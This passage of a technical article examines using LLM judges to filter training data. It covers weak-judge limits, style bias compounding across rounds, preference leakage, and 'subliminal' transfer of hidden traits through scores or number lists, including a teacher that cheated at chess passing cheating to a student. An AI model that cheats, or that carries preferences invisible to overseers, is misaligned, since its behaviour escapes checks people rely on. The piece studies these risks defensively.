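Another result from the same paper is more relevant to filtering. Suppose a judge marks answers to two-choice questions by comparing them with its own. If several models get right everything the judge does, and more, the judge will rank them in exactly the wrong order. Each additional question a model gets right is one where it differs from the judge, so the judge marks it wrong. In a filter, the same mechanism would lower $t$ on revisions where the generator outperforms the judge, and the kept set would drift towards answers the judge could have written itself.

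### Checking can be easier than writing

The case for weak judges is that people often assess work they couldn't have produced. A program that checks proofs is much simpler than one that finds them, and running a test on code takes less skill than writing the code. In the warfarin example, the generator has to write a clear, complete and tactful answer, while the judge only has to know one drug interaction and check whether the answer mentions it. Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks where judging is much easier than answering.

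There is some evidence from a demanding field that a judge can rank answers well even when it is weaker than a model it assesses. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 realistic management tasks and graded six models' answers. DeepSeek V4-Pro also graded the answers, although it is almost certainly weaker than Fable 5, the best model in the test. It put the six models in the same order as the experts did. Its rankings of the answers to individual tasks also matched an individual expert's (a correlation of 0.47 to 0.51) better than two experts' rankings matched each other (0.34 to 0.43).

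Arnal and colleagues warn against reading too much into those correlations, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point scale, it gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and it gave Mistral Large 2.72 where they gave 3.04. A judge that overrates a strong model will accept too many of its bad revisions. The overrating disappeared when the judge checked answers against a list of specific requirements for each task. It then credited every model with meeting fewer requirements than the experts did, by margins that ranged from slight to considerable. This was only one judge, but the result suggests that a developer with a weak judge should ask it about specific requirements, such as whether a revision warns about bleeding, rather than how good the revision is.

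### Can the trained model outgrow the judge's mistakes?

A model trained on flawed verdicts doesn't necessarily copy all the flaws. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model usually ended up more accurate than the small one. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when the training method also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers.

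They measured success by how much of the gap the larger model closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered half of the 20-point gap. This is probably because it already has some grasp of the task from its earlier training and mainly needs the labels to identify which task to do, so random mistakes in them largely cancel out.

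The results were worst on the task most like judging, which was learning to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On that task, the strong model typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. A weak judge's mistakes are also systematic. If it regularly accepts confident answers to questions it can't answer itself, the generator can easily learn to sound confident.

Later work has done much better on at least one problem. According to the website Intelligibberish (2026), researchers at Anthropic had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong training in April. In five days, at a cost of $18,000, the agents found methods that recovered 97% of the gap. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. But Anthropic could measure the gap only because it had true labels. A developer who filters free-form revisions usually has none, so they can't tell which method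 works best on their own data.

The setting also differs, because the strong model in these experiments learned to give labels, whereas a filtered generator learns to write the texts that pass. The closest match is a developer who trains a classifier on a weak judge's verdicts and uses that classifier as the filter. For the generator itself, weak-to-strong training is only a reason to hope that a purity of 89% does less damage than it might seem to.

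### If the judge is stronger, why not train on its answers?

Developers with access to a judge much stronger than their generator could have the judge write the answers and skip the filter, which may cost less. In the running example, each prompt is about 200 tokens and each answer about 300. GPT-6.2 Astra would write 50,000 answers for $680 at full price, compared with $2,800 for judging 50,000 pairs in both orders.

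Training on the strong model's own answers might also give better data. Suppose the strong model gives good answers to 95% of the prompts and, as a judge, has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, while the generator has $p = 0.80$. Filtering leaves 39,000 revisions with a purity of 97.4%. Training on the strong model's answers gives 50,000 examples with a purity of 95%. The filtered set is slightly purer, but because a filter can only choose among texts the generator is able to write, it has almost no good examples for the 10,000 prompts the generator got wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

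Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this choice in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Popular recipes at the time fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers, then trained it further on GPT-4's preferences between the model's own answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the large apparent benefit of the second step came almost entirely from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no second step, beat the existing two-step recipes. They relied on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model usually picks the winner, so self-preference bias may have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's text.

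DeepSeek reported a similar result in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers and another by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own successful attempts. The model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition, while the other solved 47.0%. Mathematical answers can be checked without relying on a judge's taste, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the second model's lower score.

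There are still reasons to use the stronger model only as a judge. Training on a closed model's answers is distillation, which the provider's terms forbid more clearly than they forbid filtering. The stronger model's answers may also contain facts that the generator never learned, and training on them could lead the generator to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them. The generator's own revisions carry less of this risk. And a developer whose generator is already among the best has no stronger model's answers to train on.

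A developer could compare both approaches on a small scale before choosing. Having GPT-6.2 Astra write 5,000 answers would cost only $68, but OpenAI's restriction on developing competing models has no exception for trials.

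## How the judge's taste in style enters the trained model

An outside judge used only as a filter writes none of the training text, but its preferences still affect which revisions are kept. *Style bias* is a judge's preference for one form over another when the content is the same, commonly for longer answers or for markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. If a judge accepts markdown revisions more often than equally good ones in plain prose, the kept set contains more markdown than the generator normally writes, and training on that set teaches the generator to write more of it.

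### Selection multiplies the odds of a style

Let $s$ be the share of revisions in markdown. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $a_1$ of these and a fraction $a_0$ of the plain ones. The filter then keeps $s a_1$ of all revisions in markdown and $(1-s)a_0$ in plain prose, so the odds form of the purity formula also holds for markdown, where $s'$ is its share of the kept set:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

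Filtering multiplies the odds that a revision contains markdown by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for revisions with markdown to its rate for revisions without it. The same holds for any other feature of the text.

In the running example, suppose 40% of the 50,000 revisions use markdown, and the judge accepts 75% of those and 50% of the plain ones. It keeps 15,000 revisions of each kind, so the share of markdown rises from 40% to 50%. If the generator learns to use markdown as often as the kept revisions do, and the developer repeats the process with the same judge, the share rises to 60% in the second round, 69% in the third and 97% by the tenth.

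The shift in style depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, so a judge that accepts 15% of markdown revisions and 10% of plain ones has the same effect as any other judge with a ratio of 1.5. A stricter threshold probably raises the ratio. Suppose a judge's scores follow a bell curve and markdown raises a revision's score by 0.3 standard deviations. A threshold that accepts 50% of plain revisions then accepts 62% of markdown ones, a ratio of 1.2. Raising the threshold until it accepts only 6.7% of plain revisions and 11.5% of markdown ones increases the ratio to 1.7. A developer who raises the threshold to get better revisions may therefore also get a stronger shift in style.

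These figures assume that the model learns the distribution of kept revisions exactly. A short fine-tuning run moves the model only part of the way toward that distribution, and other training data dilutes the effect. In pairwise judging, the bias matters only when a revision differs in style from its draft, so the two acceptance rates will be close if the generator usually keeps the draft's format.

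Other conditions can make the shift larger than the formula predicts. Developers often run a finished model at a low temperature, which makes likely continuations more likely, so a model with a 60% chance of opening with a heading may do so almost every time. Preference training widens the gap between chosen and rejected texts, so if the chosen revisions use markdown more often than the rejected drafts, the trained model can end up using it more often than the kept set does.

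Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where repeated rounds lead. In their setting, a model produces several candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains on the winners. With two candidates, the probability of each text $x$ changes as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\times \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\left[\frac{2e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}\right]$$

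Here $r$ is the chooser's score and $y$ is a competing text from the same model. The factor is always below 2, so no text's probability can double in one round. But Ferbach and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring texts. A mild preference therefore leads to the same result as a strong one, but more slowly. Their proof also assumes exact learning.

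Researchers found that mixing a fixed set of reference data into every round keeps the model close to that data. In the example, the share of markdown approaches 100% without the fixed set, but settles at 50% if half of each round's training data comes from a fixed set with 40% markdown.

The developer can also correct the kept set directly. A simple count of markdown and plain revisions before and after filtering gives the acceptance rate for each. To restore markdown's original 40% share, the developer drops 5,000 of the 15,000 markdown revisions at random, which removes a sixth of the kept data. Before doing this, they should check whether the markdown revisions were simply better, by comparing the acceptance rates of markdown and plain revisions that people have labelled as good. Rebalancing doesn't bring back good plain revisions that the judge rejected, and it can't correct for traits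 that aren't visible in the text.

### How strong the bias is

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 study of the same name), measured the style bias of five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each in a markdown version and a plain prose version with the same content. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders and could call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose markdown.

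Soumik calculated length bias the same way, from pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other and averaged 2.8 times its length.

| Judge | Markdown bias | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs also shown to people | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
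| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |

On the same 30 pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The study is very small, but even with a generous allowance for error, their 57% is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

Some of this preference may be justified, since it was strongest on technical and factual questions, where headings and lists can help a reader. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). The judges' choices also didn't depend on length alone. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

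If a judge with a bias of +0.76 never calls a tie, it chooses markdown 88% of the time and plain prose 12%. Used as a filter on revisions that change only the format, it would accept 88% of those that add markdown and 12% of those that remove it, a ratio of about 7. Real revisions also change the content, which makes the ratio smaller. But the running example's ratio of 1.5 isn't extreme, since it would take a bias of only +0.20.

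These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different tastes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that one of four judges, Skywork, lacked the length bias of the others, so a developer has to test the particular judge being used. The paper warns that a judge's agreement with people can hide such differences.

Style bias can also make a judge choose worse content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87%. In some other comparisons, bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. If the bad warfarin revision had a bold heading and three bullet points, a judge might prefer it to the good one in plain prose.

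### Hiding the format from the judge

Soumik recommends either making the formatting uniform before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Making it uniform is safer. A short program can remove headings, bold and bullet marks from the draft and the revision before the judge reads them, while the developer still trains on the original versions. This adds almost nothing to the cost.

Stripping markdown before judging works less well for tables and code, where the layout carries meaning, and it has no effect on length or tone. It also hides bad formatting from the judge, so a revision that turns a two-sentence answer into twelve bullet points may look fine. Stripping should bring the ratio of acceptance rates for markdown close to 1, so the filter neither reinforces nor corrects the generator's use of markdown.

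Before preference training, the developer can also give both texts in a pair the same format. The pair then contains no difference in markdown for the model to learn from, even if the judge evaluated the texts in their original format.

Asking the judge to reason step by step is a less reliable fix. In Soumik's tests, it lowered the markdown bias of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also gave GPT-4o, which had been almost neutral on length, a length bias of +0.26. Adding a scoring rubric and judging in both orders raised Claude's markdown bias to 0.73, above the original 0.68.

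The narrow criteria that may help a weak judge also leave less room for taste than a general question about which answer is better. Two datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed give some support for this. When GPT-4 gave a general preference, the answers it preferred were 36% longer on average than the ones it rejected. When it rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, the preferred answers were 13% longer. The answers in the two datasets came from different models, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

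A judge that scores separate criteria can still be biased toward a style. One reward model that scored several attributes was neutral about lists but chose bold text 98% of the time.

### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Training might not pass a judge's bias on to the model. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from experiments with a reward model as the judge.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 7B models to earn higher scores from a reward model. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in score remained. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% remained.

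Researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the model trained with the real reward model (58%). The evaluators were also language models and may have favoured long answers. But that preference can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons.

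The reward models exaggerated a weak pattern in their training data. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If a developer saves money by training a small classifier on an outside judge's verdicts, the classifier may likewise have a stronger length bias than the judge, so the developer needs to test it separately.

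Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the judge's taste. They trained several reward models on the same preference data, adding small numbers of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or lists. Extra pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised one reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They then had each reward model choose the best and worst of Llama 3 8B's five answers to each prompt, and trained Llama on those pairs with DPO.

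Every trained model used more bold text and lists than the original, and the increase depended on the reward model's bias. For example, training with a reward model that favoured bold text produced a stronger shift towards bold. Even training with the reward model that had no added pairs increased both features, although that reward model's training data contained no examples of them.

Repeating the process with new answers from the updated model increased bias more than using more data in a single round. A model trained for one round on 20,000 prompts was about as biased as one trained for one round on 60,000, but two further rounds of 20,000 made the first model considerably more biased. The odds formula predicts this because adding data from the same round leaves the share of markdown unchanged, while a new round multiplies the odds again.

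These experiments used reinforcement learning or DPO, which probably pass on a bias more strongly than SFT on filtered revisions. Recent studies that change only the judge tend to measure quality instead of style. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), for instance, trained one model on GPT-4o's choices and another on those of a 32-billion-parameter judge, and compared their benchmark scores. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) did report length, and found that answers were about 200 characters longer after training on GPT-4o's preferences than after training on pairs ranked by model size. It is therefore reasonable to expect some shift in style from a single filtering pass, but there is little evidence on how large it would be with a current judge.

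### Balancing length and retraining the judge

A developer can try to stop a preference for length by balancing the pairs, so that for every pair in which the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer, there is one in which it is about 20 tokens shorter. Singhal and colleagues did this with the data for their reward models, and it worked well on one of three datasets. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, training shortened the model's answers from 203 tokens to 148, and they beat those of the model trained without balancing 57% of the time. On a conversation dataset, the reward model still favoured length almost as strongly as before, and the trained model won only 44% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

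Balancing can also discard much of the data in a revision filter, because revisions often add material. Suppose the judge keeps 36,000 revisions, of which 30,000 are longer than their drafts and 6,000 are shorter. A balanced set would contain only 12,000, with 6,000 of each. It is probably better to instruct the generator to keep each revision close to the length of its draft, though some drafts are bad because they leave something out.

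Deleting every formatted example is even less attractive. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, they lost 57% of their pairs, and the reward model's accuracy fell by about 4 to 8 percentage points in all four categories of a standard benchmark. They did better by training a reward model with one output for quality and another for the amount of bold text and lists, and using only the quality output. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to about 50% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

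A developer can retrain an open-weight judge, but not a closed one, to depend less on presentation. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judges on comparisons whose order, length or format they had altered without changing the meaning, so the correct verdict stayed the same. Adding this stage raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference verdicts by 1 to 3 percentage points on three test sets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses similarly altered examples to reduce biases in preference models. For a single filtering job, though, stripping the markdown is much less work.

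### Why the filtering judge shouldn't grade the result

Suppose a developer uses GPT-6.2 Astra both to filter the revisions and then to compare the new generator with the old one. The new generator was trained on texts that the judge accepted, so it may win partly because it writes in a style that the judge rates highly. The developer would see an improvement in quality that readers might not notice.

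Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related effect. Preference leakage is the extra credit a judge gives to a model trained on data from that judge or from a related model. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. Each large model then judged the copies against each other.

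Li and colleagues measured how much judges favor models trained on their own answers by comparing two judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives the copy trained on its answers a 60% win rate over the copy trained on Gemini's answers, while Gemini gives that same copy 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the two judges' average of 50%. Li and colleagues calculated the same excess for Gemini and the copy trained on its answers, then averaged the two excesses.

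The leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the smaller model. It was still 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series, and 2.8% when they were models from older series. The leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero.

Those figures are for models trained on text that the judge or its relative wrote. A revision filter is more like another experiment by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of existing answers and the smaller model learned from those choices through DPO. The leakage averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other. They tested only one pair of judges, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that a judge can favor a model trained only on its choices.

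Style explains much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without their characteristic style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format reduced it to 9.8%. Between Llama and Gemini, either change had a smaller effect, reducing leakage from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The judges recognised the models trained on their text no better than chance, while a small classifier trained for the task identified the right one of three 82.4% of the time. A judge can therefore reward a familiar style without being able to identify its source, so asking it whether it recognises the text is not a useful check.

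The developer should use a different judge to grade the trained model than the one that filtered its revisions, preferably one from another company. The two judges may still share some tastes. In Soumik's comparison, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred markdown, so a Claude judge could overrate a model that had learned to use markdown from a Gemini judge. The developer should also strip the formatting before grading, report average length alongside the win rate, and have people compare a sample of answers.

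Human labels make it possible to correct the grades afterwards. On pairs that people had already judged, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly chose a model trained on its text 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this gap, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

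### What self-judging does to style

The odds formula also describes how self-judging strengthens the generator's habits, if the generator's own acceptance rates are used in place of an outside judge's. An outside judge filters by its own stylistic preferences instead of the generator's, which helps only if the two differ. If the generator favors markdown, a judge that favors it just as much would leave the drift toward markdown unchanged, while one as neutral as GPT-4o was in Soumik's tests would slow it.

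When a model judges its own outputs, its taste may also change from round to round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar loop, in which people choose among a model's outputs and their tastes gradually shift towards what the model produces. Without outside data, an output with a large enough early lead eventually takes over completely, and people's tastes settle on it too. The winner can therefore depend on which style was ahead at the start. When each round includes enough reference data, the loop settles at the same point regardless of where it began.

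The comparison with self-judging works only if training a model on a style also makes it prefer that style when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this for one feature, how predictable the writing is. They had versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from each stage of training write short stories and judge pairs of stories written by the other family.

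Training made the models' stories more predictable but barely changed which stories the models preferred. As measured by a model from the other family, the average surprise per word fragment fell by 7% to 9% in OLMo-2's stories and by about 24% to 25% in Zephyr's. When the trained models judged which of two stories was better, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, though the data can't rule out an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

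This is mildly reassuring about self-judging, since a generator's writing can change without its taste changing too. The evidence covers only one feature, small models and ten prompts, though, and no judge read stories by its own family. But when asked which story was more creative, the trained judges in both families gave more weight to length than the untrained ones did, and their answers depended more on the order of the stories. A developer who judges with the generator can avoid any drift in taste by using a frozen copy from before the first round, but must then keep two models in memory.

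The word "creative" caused a worse problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested each judge on 60 pairs, each made up of a story and the same story with its words shuffled. Every judge passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, all the trained judges failed, and one version of Zephyr chose the shuffled text 87% of the time. A narrow criterion can therefore make verdicts worse if the judge applies it differently from how the developer intended. Running the same check on a filter's own criteria costs only $3.36 for 60 pairs in both orders with GPT-6.2 Astra.

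## Hidden traits carried by a judge's scores

A developer can count headings and bold text in the kept revisions, but some of a judge's preferences may leave no visible trace in them. Two studies from 2026 found that a judge can pass on a preference, such as a love of elephants, by scoring lists of numbers or made-up words. The effects were small. Only one of the studies tried judges from another model family, and it detected no effect with them.

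### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same procedure. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The instruction wasn't in the student's training data, but the student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

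Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Nief and colleagues had thought it did. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trainable. With 500,000 lists, a fully trainable student also acquired a strong preference for the cat. A developer who uses LoRA may therefore be more exposed, but avoiding it doesn't remove the risk.

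Other traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 44%, while training on an ordinary model's answers to the same questions left its accuracy unchanged. In another test, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists and the teacher's probabilities for each next token tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%.

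### Choosing texts can be enough

An outside judge can pass on a trait only through its choices. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how choices could do this. They measure how far a text $r$, written in response to a prompt $p$, leans towards a trait:

$$\text{lean} = \log \Pr(r\mid s,p) - \log \Pr(r\mid p)$$

Here $s$ is an instruction such as "You really love owls", and the probabilities come from a language model. The lean is positive if the instruction makes the text more likely. Most texts have nothing to do with owls and lean only slightly either way, but choosing many that lean the same way can have a noticeable combined effect.

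Suppose the leans of the 50,000 revisions in the running example average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The judge keeps the half it scores highest, and its scores correlate with the lean at only 0.05. The kept revisions then lean towards the trait by 0.04 on average, which nobody could notice by reading them. But the leans of these 25,000 revisions add up to about 1,000, while those of a random half would typically add up to about 160 in either direction.

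In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether such choices can change a model. The generator and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The generator, which had no special instruction, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was told to love a particular animal, and the team used its probabilities to calculate each continuation's lean. They then trained the generator either by SFT on the continuation with the highest lean, or by DPO with that continuation as the chosen text and the one with the lowest lean as the rejected text.

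They then asked the generator to choose its favourite from five animals and calculated its preference from the probabilities of the answers. The table shows the change in preference compared with a control model whose judge had no favourite animal. The last column comes from ordinary subliminal learning, where a model that loved the animal wrote the numbers itself.

| Judge's animal | SFT | DPO | Numbers written by a biased teacher |
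|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | +5.47 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +1.98 | +9.51 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +1.04 | +0.29 | +4.64 |

SFT on kept texts is the closest of these to a revision filter. For cats and lions, it shifted the generator's preference far less than DPO did, possibly in part because DPO used up to 30,000 examples and SFT up to 10,000. Still, SFT increased the preference for all three animals, and training on the lowest-scoring continuations instead reduced it each time, by about 0.3.

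A second round of SFT widened the gap between the generator trained on the judge's favourites and the one trained on its least favourites, from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats and from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. A second round of DPO narrowed it for all three animals.

This judge also had more influence than one in a revision filter would. It picked the best and worst of five texts, a choice with 20 possible outcomes that carries up to 4.3 bits of information per prompt, while a keep-or-drop verdict carries at most one bit. Its score also measured only the lean towards the animal, whereas an ordinary judge's verdict depends mostly on other things.

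Magistrali and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary pairwise judging. The judge saw two continuations in both orders and was asked for the letter of the one that better reflected its "inner preferences", though the team still used the probability of each letter instead of a written answer. They then trained one generator on the judge's choices and another on the same choices reversed. If the judge had passed on its preference, the first generator should have shown a stronger preference for the animal than the second on well over half of the test questions. With a judge that was only instructed to love the animal, this happened on none of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

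If anything, these figures show the opposite effect, so they aren't evidence that the judge passed on its preference. With a judge that had acquired the preference through training, the figures rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas but stayed at 2% for cats. The evidence that this more realistic kind of verdict passes on a preference is therefore weak.

### Forty-eight tests with a scoring judge

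In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, by reinforcement learning on a judge's full score, without subtracting a neutral judge's score. For each prompt, the model wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers, and training favoured the lists that the judge scored highest. Each model's judge was its own base model, which the researchers had either instructed or trained to prefer one animal.

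Each test compared two copies of the generator that started out identical. For example, one learned from a judge that preferred elephants and the other from a judge that preferred tigers. The comparison was necessary because training also changed the generators' preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferred animal, and these changes were typically 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the effect being tested.

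Two generators, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave Kim and Choi 48 combinations to test. They dropped two because the generator wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the judge's preference passed to the generator, by a statistical standard under which about 5% of such findings should be flukes. Some of the 17 used lists containing only numbers.

The effect was small. Kim and Choi's measure, $S$, is half the difference between the two generators' changes in preference, on a logarithmic scale. A typical value of 0.035 means that the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differs between the generators by a factor of

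$$e^{2S} = e^{0.07} \approx 1.07$$

If one generator is equally likely to name the elephant or the tiger, the other names the elephant about 51.7% of the time. The largest of the 17 effects is a factor of only about 1.18.

The generators' sampled answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 of the combinations and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two, where the generators differed by about 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points. With 12 tests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

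There is better evidence that the judge's preference caused the small shifts in probability. In two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced each judge's score with the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the part of the score that depended on the animal. The generators still changed as much overall, but the effect disappeared.

Replacing the scores with ranks from first to eighth made no detectable difference, so a developer can't expect to block a trait by keeping only the order. Kim and Choi didn't test keep-or-drop verdicts, which contain less information than a ranking of eight texts.

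### Four things have to go right

Kim and Choi explain the successes and failures by four conditions:

1. The trait has to affect the judge's scores. This happened in nearly every combination. Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the choice of animal also affected whether they preferred larger or smaller numbers.
2. The texts that the judge favours have to be ones that push this particular generator towards the trait. Training on a list of numbers slightly changes the probability of many unrelated words, and the changes differ from model to model.
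3. The push has to build up during training. As the generator changes, a preference that pushed it one way at first can start to push it the other way.
4. The change has to reach the words the generator uses in its answers. In one case, it affected the animal's name inside the researchers' test sentences but not the capitalised form that begins a direct answer.

A judge may pass on the trait even without being told to love the animal. When Kim and Choi changed the instruction from "You love" to "You hate", the judge's preference for certain number sizes mostly stayed the same. Out of six combinations, the trait passed in five with "love", three with "hate" and two when the instruction only mentioned having read about the animal. Words in a judge's instructions can therefore affect its scores in ways that have little to do with what the words mean.

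### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Developers have more reason to worry about a judge's manners than about its feelings toward animals, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and compared them with judges that loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The generators still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 combinations had 40 pairs of training runs.

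The judge's preference had a clear effect at some point during training in seven combinations, and at the end in six. In two of those six, the generator's preference moved in the opposite direction to the judge's. So a developer can't assume that telling a judge to love politeness will make the generator more polite.

The largest effect at the end of training was in Qwen, where a judge that preferred harshness made the generator more likely to describe itself as harsh. But the generators' choices, which Kim and Choi calculated from probabilities rather than from sampled answers, shifted towards the judge's preference in only three combinations, by at most one percentage point. The researchers also asked the generators how they behave and didn't test whether the generators' ordinary answers became harsher.

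### Why the judge's origin matters

The results from the second of the four conditions are the main reason to prefer an unrelated judge. Kim and Choi repeated all 46 usable combinations with the judge and generator from different families: Qwen scored Llama's lists, and Llama scored Qwen's. The animal still affected the judges' scores in 45 of them, but the judges favoured different lists than the generator's own model would have. They detected no transfer in any combination. With only eight pairs of runs for each, they could have missed small effects, but across all the combinations the effect was clearly weaker than when the generator's own model was the judge.

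They also detected no transfer from 8-billion-parameter judges, including those from the generator's own family. Sharing a family may therefore matter less than sharing a base model, the version before a developer trains it into an assistant. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some support for this. In its comparison of two OLMo-3-7B variants, the internal pattern for a trait in one variant also helped to predict number lists that the other wrote under the same trait. This didn't hold across families.

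For a developer, the riskiest judge is probably one built on the generator's base model but with different training or instructions. A company might create one without thinking about it, for example if it trains a small classifier on an outside judge's verdicts and starts from the generator's base model to save work. The classifier could then add hidden preferences that the outside judge couldn't easily have passed on.

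A generator that judges itself without special instructions can't pick up a trait it doesn't already have, but it might strengthen the traits it has. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may amplify existing behaviour, since in their tests it improved a skill the student already had in a weaker form. Judging with a frozen copy of the generator doesn't remove this risk, because the copy has the same base model.

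### An unrelated judge can still pass on a trait

Studies of text written by a teacher model also suggest that traits transfer much more strongly between models with a shared origin, but can transfer without one. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number lists, written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron, although Nemotron could learn the skill through direct training.

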